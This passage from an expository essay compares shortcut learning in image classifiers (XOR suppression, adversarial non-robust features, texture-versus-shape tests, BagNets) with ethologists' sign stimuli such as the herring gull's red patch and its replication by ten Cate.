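In a very brief first phase, the weights on *x*₃ align so that each unit's response to *x*₃ pushes the answer in the direction that usually matches the label. These weights then grow exponentially. The weights used for XOR can also grow, but they start much smaller, and *x*₃ soon determines nearly every answer.

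Suppression begins in the last stage, which takes up most of training. How much an example changes the weights depends on its margin *γ*, which measures how far the network's score favours the right label. With the loss used here, an example's effect is proportional to 1/(1 + *e*^*γ*), which is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and less than 0.007 when it reaches 5. Once *x*₃ gives the majority examples large margins, they barely change the weights, although the network would have to learn most of what it could about XOR from them. Each minority example still has a large effect, but there are few of them, and *x*₃ now largely determines which units are active, leaving *x*₁ and *x*₂ little influence. The growth of the XOR weights slows exponentially.

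LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as *d* increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even with about as many examples as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR without *x*₃. The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log *d*. It concerns one artificial task and a network much simpler than an image classifier.

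If the minority share stays constant, the outcome can be different. The weights on *x*₃ overshoot and then shrink, which gives the signal a chance to grow. In simulations with a large enough minority, several units picked up XOR around step 500. The network ended up with one set of units for the signal and a separate set for *x*₃, which it never entirely lost. For an idealized single unit, the authors calculate that the signal grows at a rate of

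*R*(*λ*) = 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*)

This is about 0.28 when the minority makes up 5% of the data and 0.09 when it makes up 1%, so learning is much slower when exceptions are rarer. There is still no full proof for the constant case.

LaBonte and Muthukumar think last-layer retraining works because the units form separate sets, so a new last layer can give more weight to the set that carries the signal. Their proof covers an extreme case, in which there would be almost no signal to find. The Dominoes results fit this reasonably well, since the intended feature was hard to recover only when cars and trucks, the most difficult images, always came with the matching digit. The result for Waterbirds with no exceptions seems not to fit, because the network still recognized 94% of birds on grey backgrounds. This is probably because it had learned its bird features from ImageNet, whereas the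 XOR network is trained from scratch.

Networks that rely on a shortcut don't always represent the intended feature as well. They are more likely to do so when the training data include some exceptions to the shortcut, when the feature isn't much harder to learn than the shortcut, or when they learned the feature in earlier training.

### Patterns that people do not notice

Networks also respond to patterns that no experimenter would think to list as cues. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give the wrong answer. In a well-known case, a change too slight for people to see led a network to label a panda as a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces such errors to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well in ordinary data but are brittle and make no sense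 to people.

In their main experiment, they first trained a network on correctly labelled pictures and made adversarial examples, which are slightly altered pictures that fooled it. They then trained a second network only on these altered pictures, each labelled with the first network's wrong answer. For instance, if the first network mistook an altered picture of a dog for a cat, the second network was trained on that picture with the label "cat". Although these labels look wrong to a person, the second network still learned to label unaltered pictures correctly. The slight changes must have carried information about what real cats look like to a network, since the visible dog could not have taught it to recognize cats.

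In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network to resist adversarial changes and used its features to build a dataset without the non-robust patterns. Other networks trained on this dataset were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures, because the missing patterns help with classification.

Wallace objected that the first network had simply passed on what it had learned, because it had been used to choose the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried the information. That seems a sound defence of the claim that these features predict labels, but it doesn't establish what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small details that people do recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples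 Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not use such features and instead exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights.

The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, suggests that some of these patterns may be artefacts, a third possibility besides real patterns and random noise. Artefacts, in his sense, are systematic, repeatable patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. The Doppler effect is an example. A listener who doesn't know about it may think that a passing train's horn changes its note, but a forecaster who understands it can use it to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

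Buckner's closest example to a neural network is the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps suddenly, but near the jump the sum overshoots. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's value there. In a heart recording, it could help someone time the beats but seriously mislead someone setting a pacemaker's voltage, so whether it counts as an error depends on the purpose. A network's layers also transform their input many times, and Buckner thinks they may well produce their own predictive artefacts, although he does not show that any particular non-robust feature is one.

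These hidden patterns may resemble sign stimuli even though people can't see them. Anyone can see a red patch, but animals also use cues that are invisible to people. Mayflies find water by its polarized light, and Buckner notes that many animals have a fourth type of colour receptor, so a patch of plumage that looks dull to people may stand out in a bird's mating display.

Networks and animals are more likely to differ in how brittle their cues are. Gull chicks will peck at a painted stick, so their response survives a crude copy of the cue and the loss of nearly everything else. A non-robust feature can disappear, or turn into evidence for another class, after a change that a person would not notice. Networks that rely on such features have many more cues available than the textbook gull chick, and some of those cues are much more fragile.

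### What animals perceive but do not respond to

A defender of the comparison can reply that animals also perceive more than they respond to, as Tinbergen's concept of a sign stimulus allows. If so, the counterpart of the releasing mechanism is the network's last layer or two rather than the whole network. In those layers, some of the available features come to determine the output and others lose their influence.

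Tinbergen's best example is the diving beetle *Dytiscus*. By his account, it has well-developed eyes and can learn to respond to things it sees, but it uses only smell and touch to hunt. It ignores a tadpole moving inside a glass tube. When meat juice is in the water, it starts to hunt and seizes any solid object it touches.

The beetle's case is quite close to that of networks that hold an intended feature without using it. Teaching the beetle to respond to a visual signal is somewhat like refitting a network's last layer, since both show that the system had information available that it was not using. The beetle also uses its eyes for other behaviour, much as a Waterbirds network may have learned its bird features during pretraining on ImageNet.

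The evidence from animals is weaker. Kirichenko and colleagues could freeze a network's layers and test whether the features distinguished the things the network confused. Tinbergen's argument relies on behaviour, and a beetle that can learn some visual signal may still be unable to pick out a tadpole by sight. Learning might also change the beetle's visual system, whereas a network's frozen layers do not change.

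Even if the beetle does see the tadpole well, it resembles only some of the networks. It is like those trained on fully matched Dominoes, where the intended feature was present but had no effective influence. The ordinary Waterbirds network is different because it responded to both the bird and the background. Before any refitting, it classified 74.9% of its worst group correctly, whereas a network that used only the background would have got every one of those pictures wrong.

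## The view that textbook sign stimuli were too simple

A third view of the comparison is that the "one red spot" of the textbooks is a simplification. On this view, animals usually weigh several cues together or respond to how cues are arranged, so they are more like networks than the textbooks suggest. The ordinary Waterbirds network, for example, responded to both the bird and the background. Much of the evidence about animals comes from researchers who repeated or extended the classic experiments.

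### The herring gull's patch, repeated

Goethe compared stuffed heads with and without a red patch, so he could not show that red works better than any other colour. Tinbergen tried to find out whether it does by using cardboard models of a herring gull's head. The models had yellow bills with patches in various colours and positions, and he counted how often young chicks pecked at each. Ten Cate and colleagues point out that, in the data Tinbergen published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch, although biologists often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red.

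Tinbergen later blamed his own design, in which he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other. Gull chicks respond less to a model they see repeatedly because of habituation, a simple form of learning in which the response to a harmless stimulus weakens with exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chick pecks 10 times at a model on its first showing, then 8, 6 and 4 times on the next three. A model shown twice would average 9 pecks per showing and a model shown four times would average 7, even if the chick liked them equally at the start. Tinbergen therefore applied a correction factor to the figures for red, which moved red into first place.

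Later accounts left out the correction. In an essay called *Niko Tinbergen and the red patch on the herring gull's beak*, ten Cate compared the surviving data with Tinbergen's publications over the years. He found that the accounts moved further from the data over time, with sizeable discrepancies in when and how Tinbergen did the experiment and what the results were. Tinbergen eventually described presenting all the models equally often, a test he never carried out. Machteld, a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, recalls in a blog post that Tinbergen left data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Ten Cate noticed the discrepancies in these data sheets, and students on one of his courses suggested repeating the experiment.

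Tinbergen (1955), an article in the magazine *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* ("Herring gull news"), gives an idea of how the simplification happened. Tinbergen cited his 1948 article for the statement that newly hatched chicks tend to peck at all red objects within reach, but left out the black patch. He added a letter from a ten-year-old girl whose sister had met a tame young gull on a coastal walk. The gull had pecked hard at a red scab on the sister's knee, but it was already just able to fly, so the story is poor evidence about hatchlings.

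Ten Cate and colleagues ran two experiments. The first repeated the original, using replicas of Tinbergen's models and showing the red-patched one more often than the rest. Red again did not rank first. The second was the experiment that Tinbergen had described but not done, with every model shown equally often. This time red ranked first, and the order of the other models did not change. Comparing the two experiments also confirmed that the extra showings had disproportionately reduced the chicks' interest in red.

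Tinbergen was thus right about the flaw, and his corrected figures match the new results reasonably well. Chicks still prefer red, and the patch still influences pecking. But his original data support less than textbooks have claimed, and the idea that only one specific stimulus triggers the response looks doubtful. Chicks will peck more at a black patch than at a red one they have seen too often, so they are not simply detecting red. Some of the effect presumably comes from the contrast between a dark patch and a yellow bill.

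Popular accounts have changed little since the replication. PRI (2014), an American public radio organisation, told its listeners that Tinbergen's experiments had clearly shown that the red spot was a crucial visual cue. This is still a fair summary of how chicks behave, but not of how researchers discovered it.

### Bills with and without heads

Work on other gulls gives a stronger reason to doubt that the spot alone triggers pecking. In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) found that many different stimuli could set off pecking in chicks with no experience of a parent, and that the chicks quickly adjusted their responses as they gained experience. Reviewing earlier work on gulls and terns, she describes chicks as attracted to objects that are long, slender and upright, striped or spotted, often red, and moving at eye level. A parent also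 signals to its chicks by crouching, stretching its neck towards the ground and giving a long, falling "mew" call.

The clearest numbers come from laughing gulls, an American species. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman (1962) took chicks from their nests in a North Carolina colony and showed each one five painted cardboard models in random order. He held each model in front of the chick for a minute, moved it slightly and counted the pecks. Ten chicks saw the first set of models, which separated the bill from the head.

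| Model | Mean pecks per minute |
|---|---|
| Complete head and bill | 19.2 |
| Bill on an irregularly shaped head | 14.2 |
| Bill with part of the head | 7.4 |
| Bill alone | 7.1 |
| Head without a bill | 1.1 |

The bill matters most, since removing it cut the response by 94%. But removing the head also cut it by 63%, even though the textbook account would treat the head as background. The bill alone and the head alone drew a total of 8.2 pecks a minute, less than half the rate for the complete model, and nine of the ten chicks pecked more at the complete model than at the two separate parts combined.

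Details of the bill also mattered. In a second set of models, a bill with a rounded tip and a very short bill each drew about 10 pecks a minute, against almost 27 for the standard one. In a third set, which included heads of other species, a detailed laughing gull head drew 23.3 pecks a minute and a herring gull head only 5.9, even though the herring gull model had the famous red spot. When chicks pecked at that model, they aimed at both the spot and the tip of the bill. A cue can therefore guide where a peck lands without doing much to trigger pecking.

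The samples are small, and Hailman's chicks ranged from newly hatched to nearly ready to fly. Some had been fed by laughing gull parents for weeks, so they may have learned what a parent's whole head looks like. Hailman also notes that neither the shape of the head nor its presence affected pecking in herring gulls or European black-headed gulls, although researchers tested the three species by different methods and at different ages. The textbook account may be based on one of the species it fits best.

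### Red and the male stickleback

The other standard example has held up less well. In the breeding season, a male three-spined stickleback develops a red throat and belly and defends a territory around his nest. In the 1930s, Tinbergen and his students at Leiden showed model fish to territorial males. According to the textbook account, the males attacked crude models with red undersides and largely ignored accurate models without the red. Tinbergen also said that males in tanks by a window tried to attack a red mail van passing in the street.

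Several later researchers could not reproduce the effect. William Rowland and Piet Sevenster re-examined the classic tests in 1985 and did not find that red reliably increased attack. In some other experiments, males attacked duller models at least as much as red ones. But in 1990 Nicholas Collias published statistical evidence that males do respond aggressively to red, and Rowland and a colleague later reported that the response depends on context.

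One explanation for the disagreement is that red has two effects. It marks a fish as a rival, which provokes attack, but it also signals a male in good condition, which may intimidate the defender. A count of bites measures only the net effect, which could easily shift with how secure the defending male is or how close the model fish comes to his nest. If so, red matters a good deal to sticklebacks but does not automatically trigger attack.

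Hailman's chicks showed something similar on a smaller scale. When he added white "food" to the bill of the detailed laughing gull head, pecking fell from 23.3 to 1.9 a minute, and chicks often turned away and tried to hide in a corner of the box. The addition seems to have frightened them. Anyone who counted only pecks might have concluded that the chicks did not recognise a parent.

### How separate cues add up

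Well before these retests, ethologists had a rule for how several cues act together, called heterogeneous summation. Different kinds of cue each contribute to a single response, so more of one can make up for less of another. Alfred Seitz, a student of Lorenz's, proposed the rule around 1940 from work on fighting and courtship in cichlid fish.

The most thorough test used herring gulls, which usually roll an egg back in with their bill if they find it just outside the nest. Gerard Baerends, a former pupil of Tinbergen's, used this habit to study what gulls treat as an egg. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about two hundred fake eggs and took them to a colony on the island of Terschelling. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, reports that Baerends, Rudolf Drent and their group spent twelve breeding seasons on the project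 between 1951 and 1974. They offered the birds choices between pairs of dummies, partly to test Lorenz's idea of a releasing mechanism.

The gulls' choices depended on size, shape, ground colour and speckling. They generally preferred larger dummies, but also showed a weaker preference for the normal size, probably because very big eggs frightened them. They preferred egg shapes to cylinders and prisms, though less strongly than one might expect. Their favourite colour was green, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red, even though brown is close to the usual colour of a real egg. They also preferred many small, dark speckles on a light ground. The museum's simpler account is that gulls care about size and shape and hardly at all about colour or dots. Size may well have had the largest effect, but some colours were unattractive enough to make gulls stop incubating.

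When Baerends's group varied several features at once, each one seemed to add its own amount to a dummy's attractiveness. To use invented values, a plain brown dummy of normal size might score 10 points, with speckles adding 3, a green base color adding 2, and each step up in size adding 1.

- A green, speckled dummy of normal size scores 10 + 2 + 3 = 15.
- A plain brown dummy five steps larger scores 10 + 5 = 15, so a gull offered these two should choose each about half the time.
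- Without its speckles, the green dummy scores 12, and a plain brown one needs to be only two steps larger to match it.

Under this rule, speckles add 3 points whether the egg is small or large, and no single feature is essential. The rule also explains how a bird can prefer a dummy to a real egg if the dummy improves on every feature.

The rule has the same form as the weighted sum in a network's last layer, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that bird and background contribute roughly additively to Waterbirds scores. A gull choosing an egg and a network classifying a bird can therefore both be roughly described by a list of cues and a weight for each. This similarity is only in the arithmetic. Nobody has shown that a gull's brain holds such a list, and many different mechanisms could produce choices that look additive.

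Hailman's results for laughing gulls don't fit a simple sum, since the bill and head together drew more than twice the pecks that they drew separately. Part of the reason may be that the chick's nervous system adds the cues but pecking rises faster than their total. The square-root scale that Hailman used for his statistics reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it. Alternatively, the head may make the bill itself more effective, which separate weights for each cue can't express.

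Gulls are even less selective about what they remove from a nest. Black-headed gulls carry away broken eggshells after their chicks hatch, which makes the brood harder for crows and herring gulls to find. *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull* describes large-scale tests with dummies that varied in colour, shape, size and distance from the nest. The gulls carried off dummies of every colour, but were especially likely to remove khaki ones, the usual ground colour of their eggs, and white ones.

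### Cues that depend on arrangement

Some responses depend on how the parts of a stimulus relate to one another, so no part has a fixed effect of its own. Tinbergen saw an example by accident after he and a colleague set up a stuffed black-headed gull in a forward-leaning threat posture. A male attacked it furiously, bending the wires that held it to the ground until it leaned further back. To the researchers, it now looked like a female begging for food. The male stopped attacking, began to coo, brought up a large earthworm and laid it in front of the model. The stuffed bird's colours, feathers and size had not changed. Tinbergen called such observations suggestive but incidental, and wanted more of them before drawing conclusions.

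Sticklebacks also respond to posture. When experimenters held a puppet fish in the posture of a courting female and moved it towards a male, he tried to lead it away as he would a mate. When they held the same puppet in a threat posture, he threatened it.

Beginning in the 1960s, Jörg-Peter Ewert tested this kind of observation systematically in common toads. A hungry toad sat in a glass container while a small dark bar moved around it. Toads turn to face a moving object they take for prey and then snap at it, so Ewert could measure the response by counting turns. The toads turned and snapped when the bar moved along its long axis, as a worm does, but ignored it when it stood upright and moved across that axis. Lengthening the bar in the direction of movement strengthened the response up to a point, while lengthening it across that direction weakened the response.

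The toad responds to whether the bar's long axis lines up with the direction of movement. It can't be using the bar's size, shape, darkness or speed alone, because these are the same in both tests. It can't be responding just to horizontal bars either, because it also treats an upright bar moving up or down as prey. Toads respond to this relation even though it has the same logical form as LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task, which a linear shortcut could keep a network from learning. The relation is arguably the best-known sign stimulus after the gull's red spot.

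Ewert and his colleagues also looked for the cells responsible, and found neurons in the optic tectum, the main visual centre of a toad's midbrain, that fired strongly to the worm-like bar and weakly to the upright one. After they damaged a neighbouring region, the pretectum, toads snapped at bars in either orientation and even at large moving objects that they would normally avoid. The simplest interpretation is that the tectum responds to small moving things in general, and the pretectum inhibits that response when an object extends too far across its direction of movement. Two fairly crude detectors would then together produce a response to a relational cue.

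### What defenders of the concept keep

A biologist who still finds sign stimuli useful can accept nearly all of this. Tinbergen's definition allowed a sign stimulus to consist of a few parts of a situation, not just one, and he discussed summation and relational cues in his books. The "one red spot" picture comes at least as much from textbooks and popular retellings as from the theory, even if his own later accounts encouraged it.

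A small number of cues still accounts for most of the response. Hailman's chicks nearly stopped pecking when the bill was missing, whatever else they were shown. Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013), in *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, used a dummy head to vary only the size of the spot, within the range found on real adults. Spot size strongly affected how intensely chicks begged, which is difficult to explain if the spot is a minor cue.

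Animals can also respond to part of a stimulus when the rest is missing. A toad snaps at a strip of card with no legs, head or smell, a laughing gull chick pecks seven times a minute at a detached bill, and a robin will threaten a tuft of red feathers. Summation even helps to explain this, because a response that depends on the combined strength of several cues can occur whenever those present add up to enough.

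The egg experiments support another part of Tinbergen's account, that a sign stimulus is tied to a response rather than to an object. The features that herring gulls preferred in eggs were largely specific to incubation. Red was the least preferred egg colour, though chicks of the same species favour red on a bill. But learning had some influence on a response that seems innate, since gulls that had sat on peculiar dummies later preferred to retrieve them unless this conflicted with a strong existing preference. Baerends and Drent considered the innate releasing mechanism as an explanation for their results but rejected it in favour of their own model.

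The single cue and the lock-and-key mechanism look hardest to defend, while the claim that animals ignore most of what they could perceive is still well supported. This removes one supposed difference between animals and networks, since a gull adds up evidence from several cues, much as a classifier combines evidence from a bird and its background. The number of cues may still differ. A gull's choice of egg depends on perhaps four or five properties that an experimenter can name and vary one at a time, whereas the last layer of a ResNet-50 combines 2,048 features, many of which have no name.

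## Whether one cue controls the response: texture and shape

The best-known claim that networks respond mainly to one cue is about texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or brickwork. If a classifier recognized cats by their fur, and their outline made little difference, fur would affect it much as textbooks say the red patch affects gull chicks. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by giving networks pictures that combined the texture of one thing with the shape of another.

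### A cat with elephant skin

One picture combines the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave a 71.1% probability of "tabby cat" to the original cat photograph and an 81.4% probability of "Indian elephant" to a close-up of the skin. For the combined picture, it assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant" and nearly all the rest to a kind of lemur and a black swan.

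The researchers collected ten photographs of objects on white backgrounds and three pictures of textures for each of 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and car. An animal's texture was usually its skin or fur, while a man-made object's texture was often a crowd of similar objects, such as many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study classified every source picture correctly.

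Style transfer then combined the pictures in pairs. It adjusts an image until a network's responses to it have the same layout as its responses to the object photograph and the same overall statistics, such as which features tend to occur together, as its responses to the texture picture. Each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category had five images, for a total of 1,280. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

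Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The shape score is *n*ₛ/(*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ), where *n*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ is the number that match the texture.

| Viewer | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
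| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

To test whether the training pictures caused the preference for texture, the researchers made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with each picture redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture then gives no information about the category, while the overall shape mostly survives. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures followed shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture is not a fixed property of the network's design. In Kirichenko and colleagues' test, refitting only the last layer had a much smaller effect, which suggests that most of the change happens in earlier layers.

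The network trained on stylized pictures had the right label among its top five answers, out of 1,000, for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The network trained on ordinary pictures did so for only 16.4% of stylized ones. In that respect texture fits the definition of a shortcut, since a rule that worked well on ordinary pictures failed when texture stopped indicating the category.

### Faults in the cue-conflict test

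Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in this test.

One objection is that the texture cue also carried colour and small pieces of shape, as an image of many bottles does. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Networks tended, to some extent, to recognize the same categories best from the texture cue as from silhouettes and edges. If style transfer had separated the cues cleanly, there should have been no such link.

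Another fault is that style transfer puts the texture in the background as well as on the object. Convolutional networks combine local evidence from across the picture, so the background adds evidence for the texture category. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports this objection with a test of 86 networks, whose shape scores rose consistently and substantially when the background texture was removed. Geirhos and colleagues had already found a milder texture preference in a control experiment that filled an object's silhouette with texture and left the background white.

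The last fault is that the people responded by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape when they were unsure. But even people told to ignore shape and click on the texture showed a substantial preference for shape. They used the same icons, so this doesn't rule out an effect, but it would be surprising if the icons explained most of a score of 95.9%. The icons can't have affected the networks.

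Kim and colleagues also object to the score itself. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognizing textures, even if it has become no better at using shape.

### Taking away one cue at a time

Instead of putting cues in conflict, Burgert and colleagues removed one at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each:

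- To disrupt global shape, the arrangement of an object's large parts, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffled them.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the contours of small parts, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

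Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds. They picked a name from an alphabetical list, rather than a silhouette, and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Viewer | Texture reduced | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
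| ResNet50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 98.7% |
| CLIP ViT, trained on pictures with captions | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Losing local shape also affected people most, though far less than it affected the network.

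A newer training recipe, with longer training and more heavily altered pictures, raised the same network's figure from 28% to 62%. Some of that gain may come from practice on pictures similar to those in the test, because newer recipes often blank out or replace parts of the training pictures. EfficientNet kept only 24% despite a fairly modern recipe, so better training doesn't always help.

The alterations differed in strength, which makes the columns hard to compare. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the edge structure. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy with half the texture might keep much less with none. Gaussian blur, which removes more texture but also more of the edges, produced broadly similar results in the study's wider comparisons, so the finding doesn't depend entirely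 on one filter.

Shuffling also creates seams between tiles. In a control test, the researchers drew the seams of an 8 × 8 shuffle onto unshuffled pictures. The standard ResNet50's score dropped to 0.54, compared with 0.07 under full shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91 with the seams alone and 0.35 with full shuffling. Seams therefore cause some of the drop, especially for ResNet50, the older network, although the drawn lines also interrupt a few real contours. The scoring rule had a smaller effect. A network got credit only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, and accepting its top answer instead raises the 28% to 36%.

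Most of the photographs were also easy cases, which a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence. But in a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, disrupting local shape also did more harm than reducing texture in 88% of them. Zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls were among the categories that depended unusually little on local shape, and people might also describe these by their patterns.

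The pattern changed with the type of picture when Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets. Losing colour seriously reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Reducing texture did the most harm on satellite pictures, where categories such as farmland consist largely of repeated patterns. The cue a network depends on therefore varies with what is useful in its training data, as expected if shortcuts are detectors fitted to an environment.

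### Which cue wins and which cue is needed

A cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when two disagree (preference), while a suppression test measures how much performance depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it (reliance). *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes the same distinction.

A network can prefer texture to shape whether or not it needs texture to recognize an object. Suppose, as an invented example, that texture gives a category 3 points, shape gives it 2, and the network names the category with the most points. For a picture of a cat with elephant skin, it answers "elephant", by 3 points to 2. In an ordinary cat picture where the nearest rival, say "fox", has 1 point, the network still answers "cat" if either cue alone is removed, so it needs neither. If "fox" has 2.5 points, the network fails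 without texture but not without shape. A conflict test cannot distinguish these two cases because texture outweighs shape in both.

This accounts for a network that prefers texture but can do without it. It doesn't account for the ResNet-50's results, because in the simple points model, losing the cue that wins conflicts never does less damage than losing the other cue. Texture won 78% of the ResNet-50's conflicts, yet disrupting local shape did far more damage than reducing texture.

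Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from where they draw the line between texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region with the same statistics throughout, which includes a crowd of bottles and the small curves within it. Burgert and colleagues count small contours as local shape. A network that responds to the curve of a bottle's neck would therefore look texture-biased in the first study and shape-reliant in the second. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the networks in the earlier work may have been relying on local shape.

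The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. The original claim was that texture matters more to networks than *global* shape. In the suppression test, the standard ResNet50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 17% when global shape was disrupted, so neither was indispensable, and both mattered much less than small-scale detail. But this was a mild test of global shape, because each of the nine large tiles can show a recognizable part of an animal, and shuffling them hardly affected people.

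*Position*, a recent paper on the evidence for texture bias, defends the claim. It compares conflict and suppression tests using simple, tightly controlled pictures, and reports that standard convolutional networks consistently favor texture over global shape when the two conflict. It attributes much of the disagreement to flawed methods and to researchers mistaking sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of whole shapes.

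Kim and colleagues reach a different result with a new set of pictures that present shape and texture separately, in 20 categories that are easy to recognize by one or the other. Their measure of sensitivity is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the right category's position in the network's ranking of all its answers, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. Texture's share of a ResNet-50's total sensitivity was 0.49, whereas its texture score on the cue-conflict pictures was 0.77. The network can therefore use either cue about equally well when it appears alone. This result doesn't show which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted, because none of the new pictures contains conflicting cues.

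They briefly criticise Burgert and colleagues' suppression study for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for still relying on ratios. Researchers have also begun to use cue-conflict and suppression tests together. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a new training method moved networks towards shape in the cue-conflict test, but describes this only as a shift in preference and treats suppression as a complementary test.

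### The same distinction in dummy experiments

Ethologists have used dummies to test both preference and reliance, and confusing the two can mislead there too. When Baerends's group offered herring gulls two dummy eggs, the gulls preferred green to brown. But they do not need green, since they incubate their own brownish eggs well. Hailman tested reliance more directly by removing the bill or the head from his dummies and measuring how far pecking fell.

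The classic stickleback test resembles a cue-conflict test with the cues split between two models, one with the red underside and one with an accurate shape. Even if males had reliably attacked the red model more, that would have shown only that red outweighed the other details under those conditions, not that males need to see red to attack.

Goethe's results with two stuffed heads fit both readings. The chicks directed 72% of their pecks at the head with the red patch. Like the shape score, this share measures preference, not the overall rate of response. It would be the same if the chicks had pecked ten times as often at both heads. Only the raw counts show how often they pecked at the head without the patch.

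The egg experiments also suggest a way to improve the cue-conflict test. Since an egg's features seemed to contribute separately, a researcher could measure the value of speckles by the increase in size needed to offset them. Cue-conflict pictures have no such scale. Kim and colleagues point out that style transfer gives no control over how strongly each cue comes through, and in one picture an elephant texture makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognizable. A series of pictures with gradually stronger texture would show how much texture a network needs before its answer switches. This would be more informative than a single percentage, and the method would also work for an agent choosing between an object's colour and its shape.

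### Adding up evidence from patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks that could not use global shape. These networks, called BagNets, are ResNet-50s altered so that each feature in the final layers depends only on a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a picture 224 pixels wide.

A BagNet classifies a picture in three steps.

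1. It turns each patch into a list of 2,048 features.
2. A weighted sum of those features gives every category a score for that patch.
3. It averages each category's scores over all the patches, and the category with the highest average wins.

For category *c*, the result is *s*_c = (1/*N*) Σ *e*_c(*p*), where *e*_c(*p*) is the evidence from patch *p* and *N* is the number of patches. The result does not depend on where the patches were in the image. In Brendel and Bethge's example, a picture of five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

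BagNets do well on ImageNet. With 33-pixel patches, the right label was among the top five answers for 87.6% of pictures, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches, top-five accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without learning much about how the parts of an object fit together, but it needs to learn this to do well on stylized pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested networks on stylized pictures, a BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of 10.0%, compared with 70.0% on ordinary pictures. A full ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylized pictures.

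The BagNets add up the evidence from each patch, so it is easy to see which patches led to an answer. They often identified a tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. They recognized book jackets by their lettering, so they labeled a picture of a miniskirt with prominent letters "book jacket". Such patches are quite like sign stimuli, since a small part of the scene is enough to produce the answer even when the object is missing.

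Whether ordinary networks work this way is a separate question. Brendel and Bethge covered several well-spaced patches of a picture, first one at a time and then all at once. If the network simply adds evidence, the drop in the category's score when all are covered should equal the sum of the separate drops:

ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* + Σ*δ*ᵢ) = Σ [ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* + *δ*ᵢ)]

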